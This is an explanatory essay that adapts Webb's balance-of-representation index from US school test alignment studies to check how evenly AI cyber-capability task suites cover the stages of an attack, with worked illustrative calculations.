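# The balance-of-representation index and the uneven spread of cyber evaluation tasks over attack stages

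## Alignment studies, attack chains and capability thresholds

The balance-of-representation index, or balance index, is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how evenly a test's questions are spread over the skills it is meant to cover. Norman Webb, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed it in the late 1990s as part of a method for checking school tests in mathematics and science. The index is 1 when every skill that appears on the test has the same number of questions, and near 0 when nearly all the questions cover one or two skills.

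Uneven coverage is also a problem for the tests that companies and governments use to judge AI systems. To find out whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack, evaluators give it a task suite, which is a set of tasks meant to measure one kind of capability. They often sum up the outcome as a pooled score, the share of all tasks that the system solved. But an attack runs through several stages, and a suite can have most of its tasks on one of them. Take a suite of 20 tasks, with 12 on reconnaissance (finding out about the target) and 8 on everything that comes after. One system solves the 12 reconnaissance tasks and nothing else. Another solves 4 of the reconnaissance tasks and all 8 of the others. Both score 60%, yet only the second has shown that it can do anything beyond looking around. (These figures are illustrative arithmetic and describe no real suite.)

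### How US states came to check their tests

Educators faced this problem decades ago and developed the alignment study, in which experts match each test item to the written expectations the test is meant to measure. *Criteria for Alignment of Expectations and Assessments in Mathematics and Science Education* (Webb, 1997) defined alignment as the degree to which expectations and assessments agree and together guide students towards what they should know. Alignment is closely related to content validity, the older idea that a test should properly represent the subject it is meant to measure.

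In *Evaluating Alignment Between Curriculum, Assessment, and Instruction*, Martone and Sireci (2009) explain that Webb uses "standard" for a broad content area within a subject and "objective" for a specific skill under it. In their example, the standard is fourth-grade number sense, and one objective under it is to read, write, order and compare numbers up to 1,000,000. Each reviewer notes which objective each test item measures. Every match is a hit, and a single item can have as many as three. The study then averages the hits over the reviewers, which can hide substantial disagreement between them about what an item tests.

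States took up alignment studies because Congress, in the Improving America's Schools Act of 1994, told them to set content standards and give tests aligned with those standards. Forte (2017), in *Evaluating Alignment in Large-Scale Standards-Based Assessment Systems*, traces the requirement to a theory of school reform in which one set of expectations drives both teaching and testing. If the test measures something else, teachers get two sets of instructions and the scores reveal little about either. States also had a legal concern, for which Webb points to *Debra P. v. Turlington*, a 1981 Florida case in which the court held that a fair test has to match what schools actually teach.

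Federal reviewers began examining the states' evidence in 1999 and continued under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. The U.S. Department of Education's 2018 guide, *Assessment Peer Review Process*, asks each state to document that its tests match its standards in content, "balance of content" and cognitive complexity. Forte notes that Congress never required every standard to appear on every test, and the guide lets a state cover the full range over several years as long as it does not systematically leave anything out. The reviews are still required, according to the Kentucky Department of Education's *ESEA State Assessment Peer Review* (2026). The federal government has encouraged states to apply for waivers since July 2025, but All4Ed's *Assessing the Assessments* reports that the two states with approved waivers, Iowa and Louisiana, did not ask to change their tests.

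### Webb's four criteria

Webb's 1997 monograph listed twelve criteria, from content to classroom practice. Alignment studies generally use four of them, and Webb's undated summary of the method, *Webb Alignment Criteria*, gives a cutoff for each. Bowzer and Dyke (2023), in *Educational Alignment*, describe Webb's approach as the most widely used in the field.

| Criterion | What reviewers check | Cutoff |
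|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | Whether the test has enough items on a standard | At least six items per standard |
| Depth of knowledge | Whether the items are as demanding as the objectives they match | At least 50% of items at or above the objective's level |
| Range of knowledge | How many of a standard's objectives have any item at all | At least 50% of objectives |
| Balance of representation | How evenly the hits spread over the objectives that have some | An index of 0.7 or higher |

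The cutoffs are conventions, and some are better justified than others. Webb arrived at six items by estimating the fewest questions that could sort pupils into those who have mastered a standard and those who have not. On his assumptions, six items would put only about 63% of pupils in the same group on two equivalent tests, and he accepts that a state reporting results for each standard would want a stricter cutoff.

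Range counts the objectives that have at least one item. The balance index measures how evenly hits are spread over those objectives, and equals 1 minus half the summed absolute differences between equal shares and actual shares of hits. Because it ignores objectives with no items, the index is incomplete without the range result. A test could leave out half the objectives under a standard, spread its questions evenly over the rest, and still score a perfect 1.

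The clearest argument for caring about balance is in the 1997 monograph, where Webb calls a test's balance insufficient when a student could pass "without knowledge of highly emphasized topics". The 20-task suite has the same problem, since an AI system could pass it without knowing such topics.

### Stages of an attack

To apply any of this to cyber tasks, reviewers need a list of what the tasks should cover, and security specialists already have two such lists.

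The older idea is the attack chain, the sequence of stages that a cyberattack typically goes through. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use the version from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares a malicious file or tool.
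3. Delivery: the tool reaches the target.
4. Exploitation: the attacker takes advantage of a weakness to break in.
5. Installation: the attacker secures a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: the attacker opens a channel for steering the compromised machines from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does whatever the attack was for, such as stealing data.

The other list is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains from real incidents. It divides this behaviour into tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as initial access (getting in) or exfiltration (getting data out), and techniques, which are the methods for reaching each goal. ATT&CK is much more detailed than the attack chain, and an attacker may return to the same tactic several times in one operation.

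ATT&CK's Execution tactic can be confused with the execution stages of the attack chain. The tactic covers getting the attacker's own code to run on a machine. From here on, "execution stages" means the whole part of the chain in which the attack is carried out, namely exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. A suite could have many tasks under the Execution tactic and still have none on command and control or actions on objectives.

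### From solved tasks to a threshold verdict

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, calls its levels High and Critical. The threshold verdict is the decision on whether a system has reached such a level. It can affect decisions such as whether the developer releases the system and to whom.

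A capability threshold describes what a system that reaches it could do. To judge whether a system has reached it, evaluators generally pick or build tasks that seem relevant to that ability, run the system on them and count the successes. They then compare the result with the threshold's description and decide, usually with a fair amount of expert judgement. Rodriguez and colleagues list the kinds of evidence in use. Capture-the-flag exercises are self-contained security puzzles with a checkable solution, and knowledge benchmarks resemble written exams. Cyber ranges simulate a more realistic environment. Uplift studies measure how much better people perform with the AI's help, and forecasting studies try to predict the effect on real attacks. Much of this evidence reaches the decision-maker as a score or a success rate.

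The main weakness is the choice of tasks, because a threshold is defined in terms of attacks, while a pooled score covers whichever tasks were available, and nothing in the calculation links the two. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that current methods typically fail to cover all the phases of an attack systematically. In their view, reconnaissance, evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access) are neglected, while the exploitation of vulnerabilities gets much of the attention. A real suite may therefore have too many tasks at a different stage from the 20-task example. Counting the tasks at each stage would show which one.

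### Treating a threshold as a standard

The method used in schools can be applied to AI by treating the threshold definition as the standard, each attack stage as an objective, and each task as a test item. Reviewers with a security background would read every task, mark the stage or stages it tests, and count the hits. With seven stages, Webb's range criterion would require tasks on at least four of them. The depth-of-knowledge criterion would require at least half of the tasks at a stage to be as demanding as the ability that the threshold describes. Categorical concurrence would hardly matter, since any suite of a few dozen relevant tasks meets its minimum of six tasks.

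Alignment studies are a decent but imperfect fit for capability thresholds. A state publishes its objectives, but a threshold definition is often only a sentence or two long and lists no attack stages, so reviewers have to choose a list from elsewhere. Even the seven-stage chain is not always divided the same way. Rodriguez and colleagues combine delivery and exploitation in a single row when they tabulate real attempts to misuse AI, which leaves six categories. A balance index computed over six categories can differ from one computed over seven, even for the same incidents.

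Long tasks are also hard to assign to stages. A school question mostly measures one skill, but an exercise in which the system works through a simulated network may involve four or five stages. Webb's limit of three hits per item would have to rise, and reviewers would need to agree on whether a stage the system merely passes through counts as a hit.

The biggest difference between school tests and cyber evaluations is that attack stages depend on one another. A pupil who is weak at fractions can still do well in geometry, but a system working alone that cannot get past exploitation never reaches the later stages, however good it might be at them. An untested stage is therefore a much more serious gap for a threshold about autonomous attacks than an untested objective is for a school test.

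The matter is less clear for a threshold about helping human attackers, because a person can supply the missing stages. Rodriguez and colleagues think the main risk of frontier AI in cyber attacks is that it makes formerly expensive stages cheap. On that view, strong results at one costly stage might be alarming by themselves, and there could be a good reason for a suite to concentrate on that stage. The balance index can show that a suite is lopsided, but not whether the imbalance is justified or accidental.

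### Whether anyone has published such a study

Nobody appears to have published an alignment study that applies the balance index to a suite of cyber tasks, though one could easily exist in a company's internal files or in a less-known part of the security literature. However, content validity has become an active topic among people who study AI benchmarks, and several works from 2025 and 2026 come close to such a study.

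The closest work is probably *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026). It studies rubrics, the weighted lists of criteria used to grade an AI agent's work, and cites Webb as a precedent for judging coverage against explicit thresholds. Its own measure of coverage instead compares the weight each objective should carry with the weight the rubric gives it, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The paper reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more of the score on the less essential requirements, so a response could fail at what matters most and still get a good mark. That figure is tentative, because a panel of personas generated by a language model decided which requirements were essential. Each rubric also covers only one task, so the results don't show how tasks are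 spread over a whole suite.

*BenchBrowser* (2026), which deals with suites, describes a tool for searching a database of 70,000 benchmark examples. A user can hold a capability fixed, vary one facet of it (such as the programming language in a coding test) and see how many examples match. For most capabilities, some facets were heavily over-represented and others nearly absent. The paper warns about a benchmark that reports a single number for debugging code when almost all its examples concern one facet, which is the same problem as in the 20-task example.

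*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% went to the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% to reliability of performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A balance index would leave out these empty categories because it includes only objectives with at least one hit. The range criterion does count them.

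*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines the scores of 56 benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, rather than their content. It checks whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing give correlated scores, and whether those that claim to measure different things give scores that diverge. This method is useful, but it could miss a bias that benchmarks share. For example, two cyber suites with the same surplus of reconnaissance tasks might agree closely.

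Matching tasks to stages may also be starting to take less work. *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models* (2025) explores using language models to match school test items to standards. One version first narrows the candidates to a small pool, from which the model picks the best. A similar method could presumably work for cyber tasks, provided the reviewers can see them. The 50 challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues used are not public, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot redo the count.

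## Webb's state studies: the formula and the 0.7 cutoff

Once reviewers have counted the hits, the balance index takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Martone and Sireci give the formula, and it also appears in an appendix to the Illinois State Board of Education's *Illinois Standards Achievement Test 2007 Technical Manual* (2007):

Balance index = 1 − ½ Σ |1/O − I_k/H|

Here O is the number of objectives under the standard that have at least one hit, I_k is the number of hits on objective k, and H is the total number of hits on the standard. The sum runs over these O objectives. So 1/O is each objective's share of hits under an equal spread, and I_k/H is its actual share.

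Suppose a standard has four objectives and reviewers find 20 hits (the figures are illustrative arithmetic):

| Objective | Hits | Actual share | Equal share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B | 7 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| D | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The differences add up to 0.60. Half of that is 0.30, and 1 minus 0.30 gives an index of 0.70, which just meets the cutoff.

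For any set of hits, 1 minus the index is the share that would have to move to make the spread equal. In this example, an equal spread would put five hits on each objective. A has four too many and B has two too many, while C and D each need three more, so six of the 20 hits, or 30%, would have to move. The formula includes the ½ because the sum counts every misplaced hit twice, as a surplus on one objective and as a gap on another. A cutoff of 0.7 therefore accepts a test with up to 30% of its hits in the wrong place, if an equal spread is the right one.

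The 0.7 cutoff is a value of the index, which gets smaller as the differences between proportions get larger. Webb describes the calculation only in words, as "considering the difference" between two proportions, so a reader could easily mistake the cutoff for a difference of 0.7.

The 0.7 cutoff allows one objective to have far more hits than the others. If the other objectives share the remaining hits equally, one objective can hold up to 1/O + 0.3 of all hits before the index drops below 0.7. With seven objectives (O = 7), that is 44% of the hits, about three times an equal share.

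### How low the index can go

In practice, the index stays well above 0 even for very lopsided tests, although Webb describes such tests as approaching 0. On a short test, it can't fall near 0.5.

Every objective in the formula has at least one hit, so the most lopsided spread possible gives one hit to each of O − 1 objectives and puts all the others, H − (O − 1) of them, on the one that remains. Only that objective has more than its equal share, so the proportion of hits that would have to move is its surplus, (H − O + 1)/H − 1/O. Subtracting this from 1 gives the lowest value that the index can take:

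Lowest index = 1/O + (O − 1)/H

The table shows what this means for tests of different sizes and the largest share one objective can hold at an index of 0.7. All the figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from real tests.

| Objectives hit | Largest share for one objective at 0.7 | Lowest index with 6 hits | Lowest index with 12 hits | Lowest index with 40 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
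| 2 | 80% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 44% | impossible | 0.64 | 0.29 |

With six hits on three objectives, the lowest possible index is 0.67, which Webb would still call "weakly" met. With six hits on four objectives, the index always meets the 0.7 cutoff, however the hits are distributed. If a reviewer finds five or fewer hits on a standard, the index can't fall below 0.7, regardless of the number of objectives.

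The oddest case is a standard on which only one objective has any hits. The index can then only be 1, so a test with every question on the same objective gets a perfect score for balance. Such a test would usually fail the range criterion, but if the standard has only two objectives, hitting one of them covers half, which is enough to pass both criteria.

The meaning of an index of 0.7 depends on the test. For a standard with six or seven hits, it is close to the worst possible result. A suite of 40 tasks over the seven stages of the attack chain could score as low as 0.29, so it can fail the 0.7 cutoff.

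### Webb's reading of the scale

As a rough guide, Webb expects an index below 0.5 when most items are on one objective and each of the others has a single item, and about 0.55 or 0.6 when two objectives dominate. An index between 0.6 and the cutoff of 0.7 "weakly" meets the criterion.

He adds that the lowest band depends on the number of objectives and hits. The two-objective band also depends strongly on them. With three objectives and 12 or fewer hits, the index is at least 0.5 even when one objective dominates as much as the formula allows. His figures for two dominant objectives work well for small standards, such as one with hits of 9, 9, 1 and 1, which has an index of 0.60. But with seven objectives and 40 hits, of which 18 are on one objective, 17 on another and one on each of the rest, the index is 0.41, which under Webb's guide would indicate a single dominant objective.

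Webb also writes that at an index of 0.7 the items are distributed over all the objectives "at least to some degree", for example with at least two items on every objective. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Five objectives with hits of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1 have an index of 0.83, which is above the cutoff, although one objective has a single item. Conversely, hits of 14, 2, 2 and 2 give every objective at least two items but an index of only 0.55. (Both sets of hits are illustrative.) The index measures how large the surpluses are, not whether each objective has a minimum number of items, so a state that wants at least two items on every objective would do better to require that directly.

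So 0.7 has less support than Webb's other cutoffs. He bases the minimum of six items on his reliability estimate, and he defends the 50% cutoffs with debatable assumptions about pass marks and about how much of a subject a test should cover. For 0.7 he offers only the example of two items per objective. He may have chosen it because it was a round number that seemed to separate good tests from bad ones.

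In *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments* (2007), Webb describes the acceptable levels for all four criteria as pragmatic decisions, and he lists five issues about when alignment is good enough without settling any of them. According to a passage in the Center for Assessment's *Alignment Turns 25 This Year* (2019), he specified the levels "for primarily pragmatic reasons", based on assumptions about the standards, the design of the test and the intended use of the results. Because those assumptions vary from place to place and change over time, he thought that judging alignment would always involve some subjectivity and that analysts should state their assumptions at the outset.

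The Center for Assessment, which advises on school testing, thinks the field has barely begun to work out how much alignment is good enough. It asks what conclusions about pupils a test that is 85% aligned would support that a test that is 65% aligned would not. Most answers so far have come from expert judgement, and the Center wants empirical studies to inform that judgement. The same question applies to the balance index, and none of these works shows that tests at 0.72 lead to better decisions than tests at 0.68.

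### Four states in 1999

Webb applied the four criteria in a 1999 study of mathematics and science tests in four states. Martone and Sireci describe the mathematics part. Six reviewers agreed on how demanding each objective was before they matched and rated the items.

The tests did well on balance of representation, because each standard's items were spread fairly evenly over the objectives that the test covered. They did worst on depth of knowledge and range, because items generally required simpler thinking than the objectives did and too many objectives had no items. Three of the four states met the criterion of six items per standard overall, but in every state at least a quarter of the standards had fewer than six.

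The good result on balance is less impressive than it looks, because having few hits or poor range makes it easier for a standard to pass. A standard with fewer than six hits can't fail on balance, and at least a quarter of the standards in each state had fewer than six. Poor range helps because objectives without items drop out of the formula. A short test of a few objectives may therefore do better on balance than a long test meant to cover them all.

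D'Agostino, Welsh and Cimetta (2005) found a similar pattern in Arizona. Their *Alignment Analysis of Arizona Academic Standards and Assessments* applied Webb's method to the state's tests, including an alternate mathematics test for pupils with significant cognitive disabilities. In their tables, the lower level of that test met the range criterion in two of the 33 combinations of grade and content area, and the balance criterion in 21. The researchers found the balance ratings surprisingly good for a test with such poor alignment, and they give two reasons. One is that the measure only includes objectives with items, which inflates it. The other is that reviewers who couldn't find a good match for an item each picked a different objective, so the items seemed more spread out than they were.

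A few content areas on the same test failed the balance criterion despite having five items or fewer. With so few items, the formula can't give a failing score for any reviewer who found at least one hit. Perhaps the software entered a zero for reviewers who found no hits, which would lower the average.

Arizona's ordinary reading test for eighth grade has a much clearer imbalance. The content area called Reading Process had 13 objectives, and reviewers found items on only six. Four of these had one item each, one had two, and the last had 15. An equal spread would be 3.5 items each, so 11.5 of the 21 items would have to move to a different objective, and the index is 0.45. The lowest possible value for six objectives and 21 hits is 0.40, which the test would have reached if one more item had moved from the objective with two to the one with 15. D'Agostino and colleagues point out that pupils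 whose teachers had covered only the objective with 15 items would do well on this part of the test.

Yet their table rates the balance as "weak", which on Webb's scale means 0.6 to 0.7, and they don't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that the rating averages the results of six reviewers who did not all match the items the same way, while the list of 15, 2 and four single items describes their combined view.

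### Illinois and Wisconsin in 2006

The study in the Illinois manual gives values of the index. In 2006, five reviewers matched the 51 items of a third-grade reading test to the state's objectives. Illinois's broad content areas, called goals, take the place of Webb's standards.

| | Goal 1: reading | Goal 2: literature |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hits | 42.2 | 12.6 |
| Average number of objectives hit | 13.6 | 6 |
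| Range | 49% (weak) | 56% (met) |
| Balance index | 0.60 (weak) | 0.70 (met) |

Both goals met the criteria for number of items and depth of knowledge. Goal 1 is unbalanced because one of its 28 objectives, in reading comprehension, accounts for 95 of the 211 hits recorded by the five reviewers.

The appendix also lists which objective each reviewer chose for each item, so readers can redo the calculation. For Goal 1, the five reviewers' individual values are 0.59, 0.58, 0.68, 0.58 and 0.59. The Illinois study treats 0.6 or less as a failure, so the test would have failed on balance by four of the five reviewers' values. The third reviewer's value raised the average to 0.602, just enough for "weak". For Goal 2, the values are 0.75, 0.70, 0.70, 0.67 and 0.68, which average 0.698, so Goal 2 meets the 0.7 cutoff only after rounding.

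The index for Goal 2 also depends on how much one question counts. The test has 50 multiple-choice questions and one extended-response question. The extended-response question is worth up to four points, and the study counts it as four hits. Most reviewers assigned it to an objective that already had other items. If it counted once, the index would be about 0.79. Cyber suites that mix long exercises with short puzzles have the same weighting problem.

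The two verdicts look even stranger when each goal's score is compared with its lowest possible value. With the averages in the table, that value is about 0.37 for Goal 1 and about 0.56 for Goal 2. Goal 2 passed with 0.70, which is 0.14 above its minimum, while Goal 1 did not pass with 0.60, which is 0.23 above its minimum. The reading items are still poorly balanced, since nearly half of them are on one objective. But comparing 0.60 with 0.70 is a poor way to judge which goal is more lopsided for its size.

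Webb's own practice suggests that a low value often matters little. *Alignment Analysis of Reading Standards and Assessments* (Webb, 2006) studies Wisconsin's reading tests for seven grades, with eight reviewers and four standards per grade. It gives verdicts on balance without the index values. 24 of the 28 verdicts were "yes", three were "weak" and one was "no". The "weak" and "no" verdicts all concerned the same standard, on working out what words mean in context. Webb says that in three of the grades the test overemphasised one of its objectives.

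Webb did not ask Wisconsin to fix the imbalance in any of these tests. He writes that it was not critical because the standard met the other three criteria. He described the tenth-grade test as fully aligned despite its "weak" rating, which he explains as a miss so small that error in the process could account for it. The fifth-grade test was rated "no", which is supposed to mean a noticeable miss, but he wanted three of its items replaced only to make the test more demanding. This seems sensible for school reading tests, where a few extra vocabulary questions do little harm, but it means that Webb used 0.7 more as a prompt to look at the items than as a pass mark.

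### Objections to the index

Forte objects to the equal spread itself. If a set of standards has five categories, the criterion favours tests that give each about 20% of the points, but there may be good curricular reasons to give some categories far more than others. Webb's 1997 monograph avoided this problem by defining balance as a match between each topic's weight in the standards and its weight on the test. Evaluators could measure weight by the number of activities, the time they take or some other rule. The 1999 version replaced those weights with equal shares.

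Webb would presumably reply that he openly assumes equal weight, at least for the range criterion, and that this gives reviewers something to calculate when a state hasn't said which objectives matter most. That is a reasonable default, but it makes a low index ambiguous, because the test could be badly built or its designers could have rightly given an important skill more room. Forte proposes comparing the test with its blueprint instead, which is the plan for how many points each category should get. She grants that somebody then has to check whether the blueprint makes sense.

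Achieve, an organisation with its own method for alignment studies, opposed scoring alignment at all. "There is no mathematical formula for matching a test to standards," it wrote in 2001, as quoted by Forte. Its reviewers discuss whether a test and the standards give similar emphasis to the same content, then write up their conclusions without a cutoff. Webb conceded part of Achieve's point in later remarks on subjectivity. However, written judgements are hard to compare across states, and outsiders can at least check a numerical result, as the Illinois codes allow them to do.

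In the Illinois study, pairs of reviewers chose the same goal for an item about 89% of the time but the same objective only about 66% of the time. The number of items per goal is therefore fairly reliable, but the balance index depends on the choice of objective, which is less reliable. Webb, Herman and Webb (2006), in *Alignment of mathematics state-level standards and assessments*, found that accounting for this disagreement made the alignment look weaker and changed which standards the test appeared to cover well. They recommend clearer objectives and more training for reviewers. Wisconsin had partly addressed the problem by having its reviewers discuss every item on which there was no majority. Agreement on objectives in that study was between 72% and 82%, though the reviewers were also more experienced than most.

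The best-known critic is probably James Popham, a professor of education at UCLA, who objected to Webb's whole method. In ASCD's *An Unintentional Deception* (2008), he argues that alignment studies have reviewers answer the wrong question. States used their tests to judge schools, so the items needed to distinguish good teaching from bad, and an item can match an objective without doing that. He imagines an objective that requires pupils to plan a route with a simple map. Reviewers might well accept a question about how maps show boundaries, because it is clearly related to map reading, but it would reveal little about whether anyone had taught the pupils to plan a route.

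Webb doesn't seem to have replied to Popham directly, but his Wisconsin report had already limited its claim, stating that the analysis covers only the agreement between test and standards and does not verify the general quality of either. This is a fair answer about the method, but it doesn't address Popham's complaint about how states used the results. States have still kept using the method. WestEd, a non-profit research organisation, has carried out alignment studies of test items for more than 25 states and national organisations, and according to Bowzer and Dyke it has largely used Webb's criteria.

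## One suite of forty tasks under different definitions of its objectives

Reviewers in Illinois and Wisconsin received their objectives from the state and only had to match items to them. Reviewers of a cyber suite would first have to decide what the objectives are, and that choice can change the balance index a great deal without any change to the tasks. Take a hypothetical suite of 40 tasks, each testing one stage of the seven-stage attack chain. (Every figure calculated from it is illustrative arithmetic.)

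| Stage | Tasks | Share of tasks | Difference from an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 16 | 40.0% | +25.7 points |
| Weaponization | 4 | 10.0% | −4.3 |
| Delivery | 4 | 10.0% | −4.3 |
| Exploitation | 8 | 20.0% | +5.7 |
| Installation | 3 | 7.5% | −6.8 |
| Command and control | 3 | 7.5% | −6.8 |
| Actions on objectives | 2 | 5.0% | −9.3 |

An equal spread would put 5.7 tasks on each stage. Reconnaissance has 10.3 more than that and exploitation has 2.3 more, so 12.6 of the 40 tasks, or 31.4%, would have to move. The index is therefore 0.686, a level at which Webb would call the criterion "weakly" met. The suite falls just short of meeting it fully, since replacing one reconnaissance task with one on installation would add 1/40, or 0.025, and bring the index to 0.711.

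Evaluators could also reach 0.7 without writing any new tasks:

| How the evaluators define the objectives | Objectives counted | Index | Webb's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven stages, all 40 tasks | 7 | 0.686 | Weak |
| Seven stages, after deleting the two tasks on actions on objectives | 6 | 0.702 | Met |
| The same 38 tasks, with the empty stage counted | 7 | 0.654 | Weak |
| Delivery and exploitation merged | 6 | 0.633 | Weak |
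| Three broad phases (24, 8 and 8 tasks) | 3 | 0.733 | Met |
| Two broad phases (24 and 16 tasks) | 2 | 0.90 | Met |
| Reconnaissance split into four objectives of four tasks each | 10 | 0.90 | Met |

With all 40 tasks in place, the index runs from 0.633 to 0.90 depending only on how the evaluators group them.

### Stages without any tasks

Deleting the only two tasks on actions on objectives raises the index but makes the suite worse, since it no longer tests whether a system can achieve the attack's goal. The formula leaves out stages with no tasks, so the deletion removes that stage's shortfall and raises the equal share for each remaining stage from one seventh to one sixth. The higher share reduces the surplus for reconnaissance, which still has 16 tasks.

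The index keeps rising as the evaluators delete more of the late stages:

| Stages still tested | Tasks left | Webb's index | Index with all seven stages counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 40 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| All except actions on objectives | 38 | 0.702 | 0.654 |
| The first five | 35 | 0.714 | 0.600 |
| The first four | 32 | 0.750 | 0.536 |

The suite in the bottom row meets Webb's balance criterion comfortably. It also meets his range criterion, because four of seven stages is 57%.

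An even worse suite can get a perfect score on the index. Suppose the evaluators write ten tasks for each of the first four stages and none for the last three. The index is 1.0 because the four stages have equal shares, and the range is again 57%. The suite meets both criteria but has no tasks on keeping a foothold, steering compromised machines or carrying out the attacker's purpose. Most of what matters for a threshold about autonomous attacks comes after the break-in, and a system could solve all 40 tasks without showing that it can do any of that later work.

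Counting the empty stages would prevent this. The same suite would then have an index of 0.571, or four sevenths, because its tasks cover four of the seven stages. When the formula includes empty objectives, a suite spread evenly over the objectives it covers has an index equal to the share of objectives covered. An uneven spread can lower the index but not raise it. A cutoff of 0.7 would therefore require tasks on at least five of the seven stages.

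Webb had a reasonable case for leaving objectives with no items out of the index. School tests are short, and he notes that limiting the number of items also limits the number of objectives a test can cover. The Illinois reading goal had 28 objectives, and reviewers found items for an average of 13.6 of them. If the index had included the rest, it could not have risen above about 0.49, however evenly the state had spread its questions over the objectives they covered. Webb's two separate criteria at least let a state see whether its problem is coverage or emphasis.

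This defence is much weaker with only seven stages, because a suite of 40 tasks can easily cover them all. The simplest remedy is to keep Webb's index and tighten the range criterion. Webb explicitly allows a state to require more than 50%. For a threshold about autonomous attacks, evaluators could reasonably require 100%.

### Merging and splitting stages

Merging stages changes the index in two ways. A surplus in one stage cancels out shortfalls in the stages merged with it, which raises the index. But the merged objective gets the same share as any other, however many stages it contains, which can lower the index.

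The three-phase version merges reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery into one phase of 24 tasks. Exploitation is its own phase with eight tasks, and the last three stages form a third phase, also with eight. An equal share would be 13.3 tasks per phase, so the first has 10.7 too many, which is 26.7% of the suite, and the index is 0.733. If the evaluators merged only the first three stages, there would be five objectives with an equal share of eight tasks each. The first would have 16 too many, and the index would drop to 0.60.

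The two-phase version divides the suite into the stages before exploitation (24 tasks) and the execution stages (16 tasks). Only four tasks would have to move for a 20–20 split, so the index is 0.90. It would still be 0.90 if all 16 execution tasks were on exploitation and none on the three stages after it. The range criterion would not reveal the gap either, since both phases have tasks.

In Webb's 1999 study, reviewers counted a broadly worded objective as covered once it had one matching item, even if the item tested only a small part of it. Martone and Sireci identify this as a limitation. A state that combined many skills in each objective would have fewer objectives to cover, so it could meet the range criterion more easily. Martone and Sireci add that the state might do worse on depth of knowledge, because an objective that combines several skills is usually more demanding than a question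 on one of them. The same would happen with cyber tasks. If "everything after the break-in" were one objective, a simple installation task would count as covering it but would be much less demanding than the objective.

Achieve's method deals with broad objectives more directly. Its reviewers use one code when an item clearly matches its objective, another when it tests only part of a compound objective, and a third when the objective is too broad to judge. Reviewers of a cyber suite who used these codes would mark each of the eight tasks in the last of the three phases as a partial match, so readers could see that no task covers the whole phase.

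Splitting an objective can raise the index just as much as merging. Suppose the evaluators divide reconnaissance into four objectives, according to whether the information concerns an organisation, its people, its networks or its machines, and find four tasks on each. There are now ten objectives, so an equal share is four tasks each. Only exploitation has more than four, and moving four of its eight tasks would make the spread equal, so the index is 0.90. Reconnaissance still has 40% of the tasks, but it now has 40% of the objectives too, so its tasks no longer count as a surplus. Splitting a stage with few tasks lowers the index. With reconnaissance as a single objective, dividing actions on objectives into two objectives with one task each would reduce the index to 0.65.

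This is a risk even if nobody is trying to manipulate the result. People tend to subdivide the areas they know best, which may well be the areas where they have written the most tasks. A team with 16 reconnaissance tasks has probably already sorted them into types, but has had no need to sort its two tasks on actions on objectives. If the team uses its own categories as objectives, the suite will look more balanced than it is.

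States also divide content differently, even when they start from the same document. *A Systematic Review of Studies Aligning SAT Math to State Math Content* (2025), from the Maryland Assessment Research Center, examined 20 studies that compared the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, with the algebra standards of 12 states. Most of these states followed the four content areas of the Common Core, a set of standards shared by many states. Florida merged the number and quantity area with the statistics area, while Georgia and Rhode Island subdivided some of the standards.

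In studies from other states, the two areas that Florida merged often failed the depth-of-knowledge criterion or met it only in part. The merged area met it at least partly in three of four Florida studies. The merger may have helped, though the studies also used different reviewers and forms of the test. Six studies estimated how many SAT questions a state would have to add or replace, and the estimates ranged from 4 to 35. The Maryland Assessment Research Center attributes such inconsistencies to differences in methods, criteria, procedures and panels, so the choice of objectives is at most part of the explanation.

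There is no neutral way to divide an attack into objectives. Rodriguez and colleagues had practical reasons to put delivery and exploitation in one row, and doing the same here gives 0.633, lower than the seven-stage result. Evaluators can choose the list of objectives before they count the tasks, explain their choice and publish the number of tasks at each stage so that others can try a different grouping. The threshold should guide the choice. If it concerns a system that carries out a whole attack alone, each stage at which the attack could fail should probably be a separate objective.

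### Treating each stage as a standard

So far, the threshold has been the standard and the stages have been its objectives. Evaluators could instead treat each stage as a standard and the techniques used at that stage as its objectives. This changes which of Webb's criteria matter.

Categorical concurrence requires six items per standard, which was easy to meet when all 40 tasks counted towards one standard. When each stage is a separate standard, each needs six tasks. Only reconnaissance (16) and exploitation (8) have that many, so the other five stages fail. No suite of 40 tasks could pass at every stage if each task counts for only one stage, because seven stages with six tasks each require 42.

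The suite would need 14 more tasks to meet the six-item rule without removing any: two each on weaponization and delivery, three each on installation and command and control, and four on actions on objectives. It would then have 54 tasks and, with the stages again treated as objectives, an index of 0.84. Reconnaissance would still have 16 tasks. The rule sets a minimum but no maximum, so it can't identify a stage with too many tasks.

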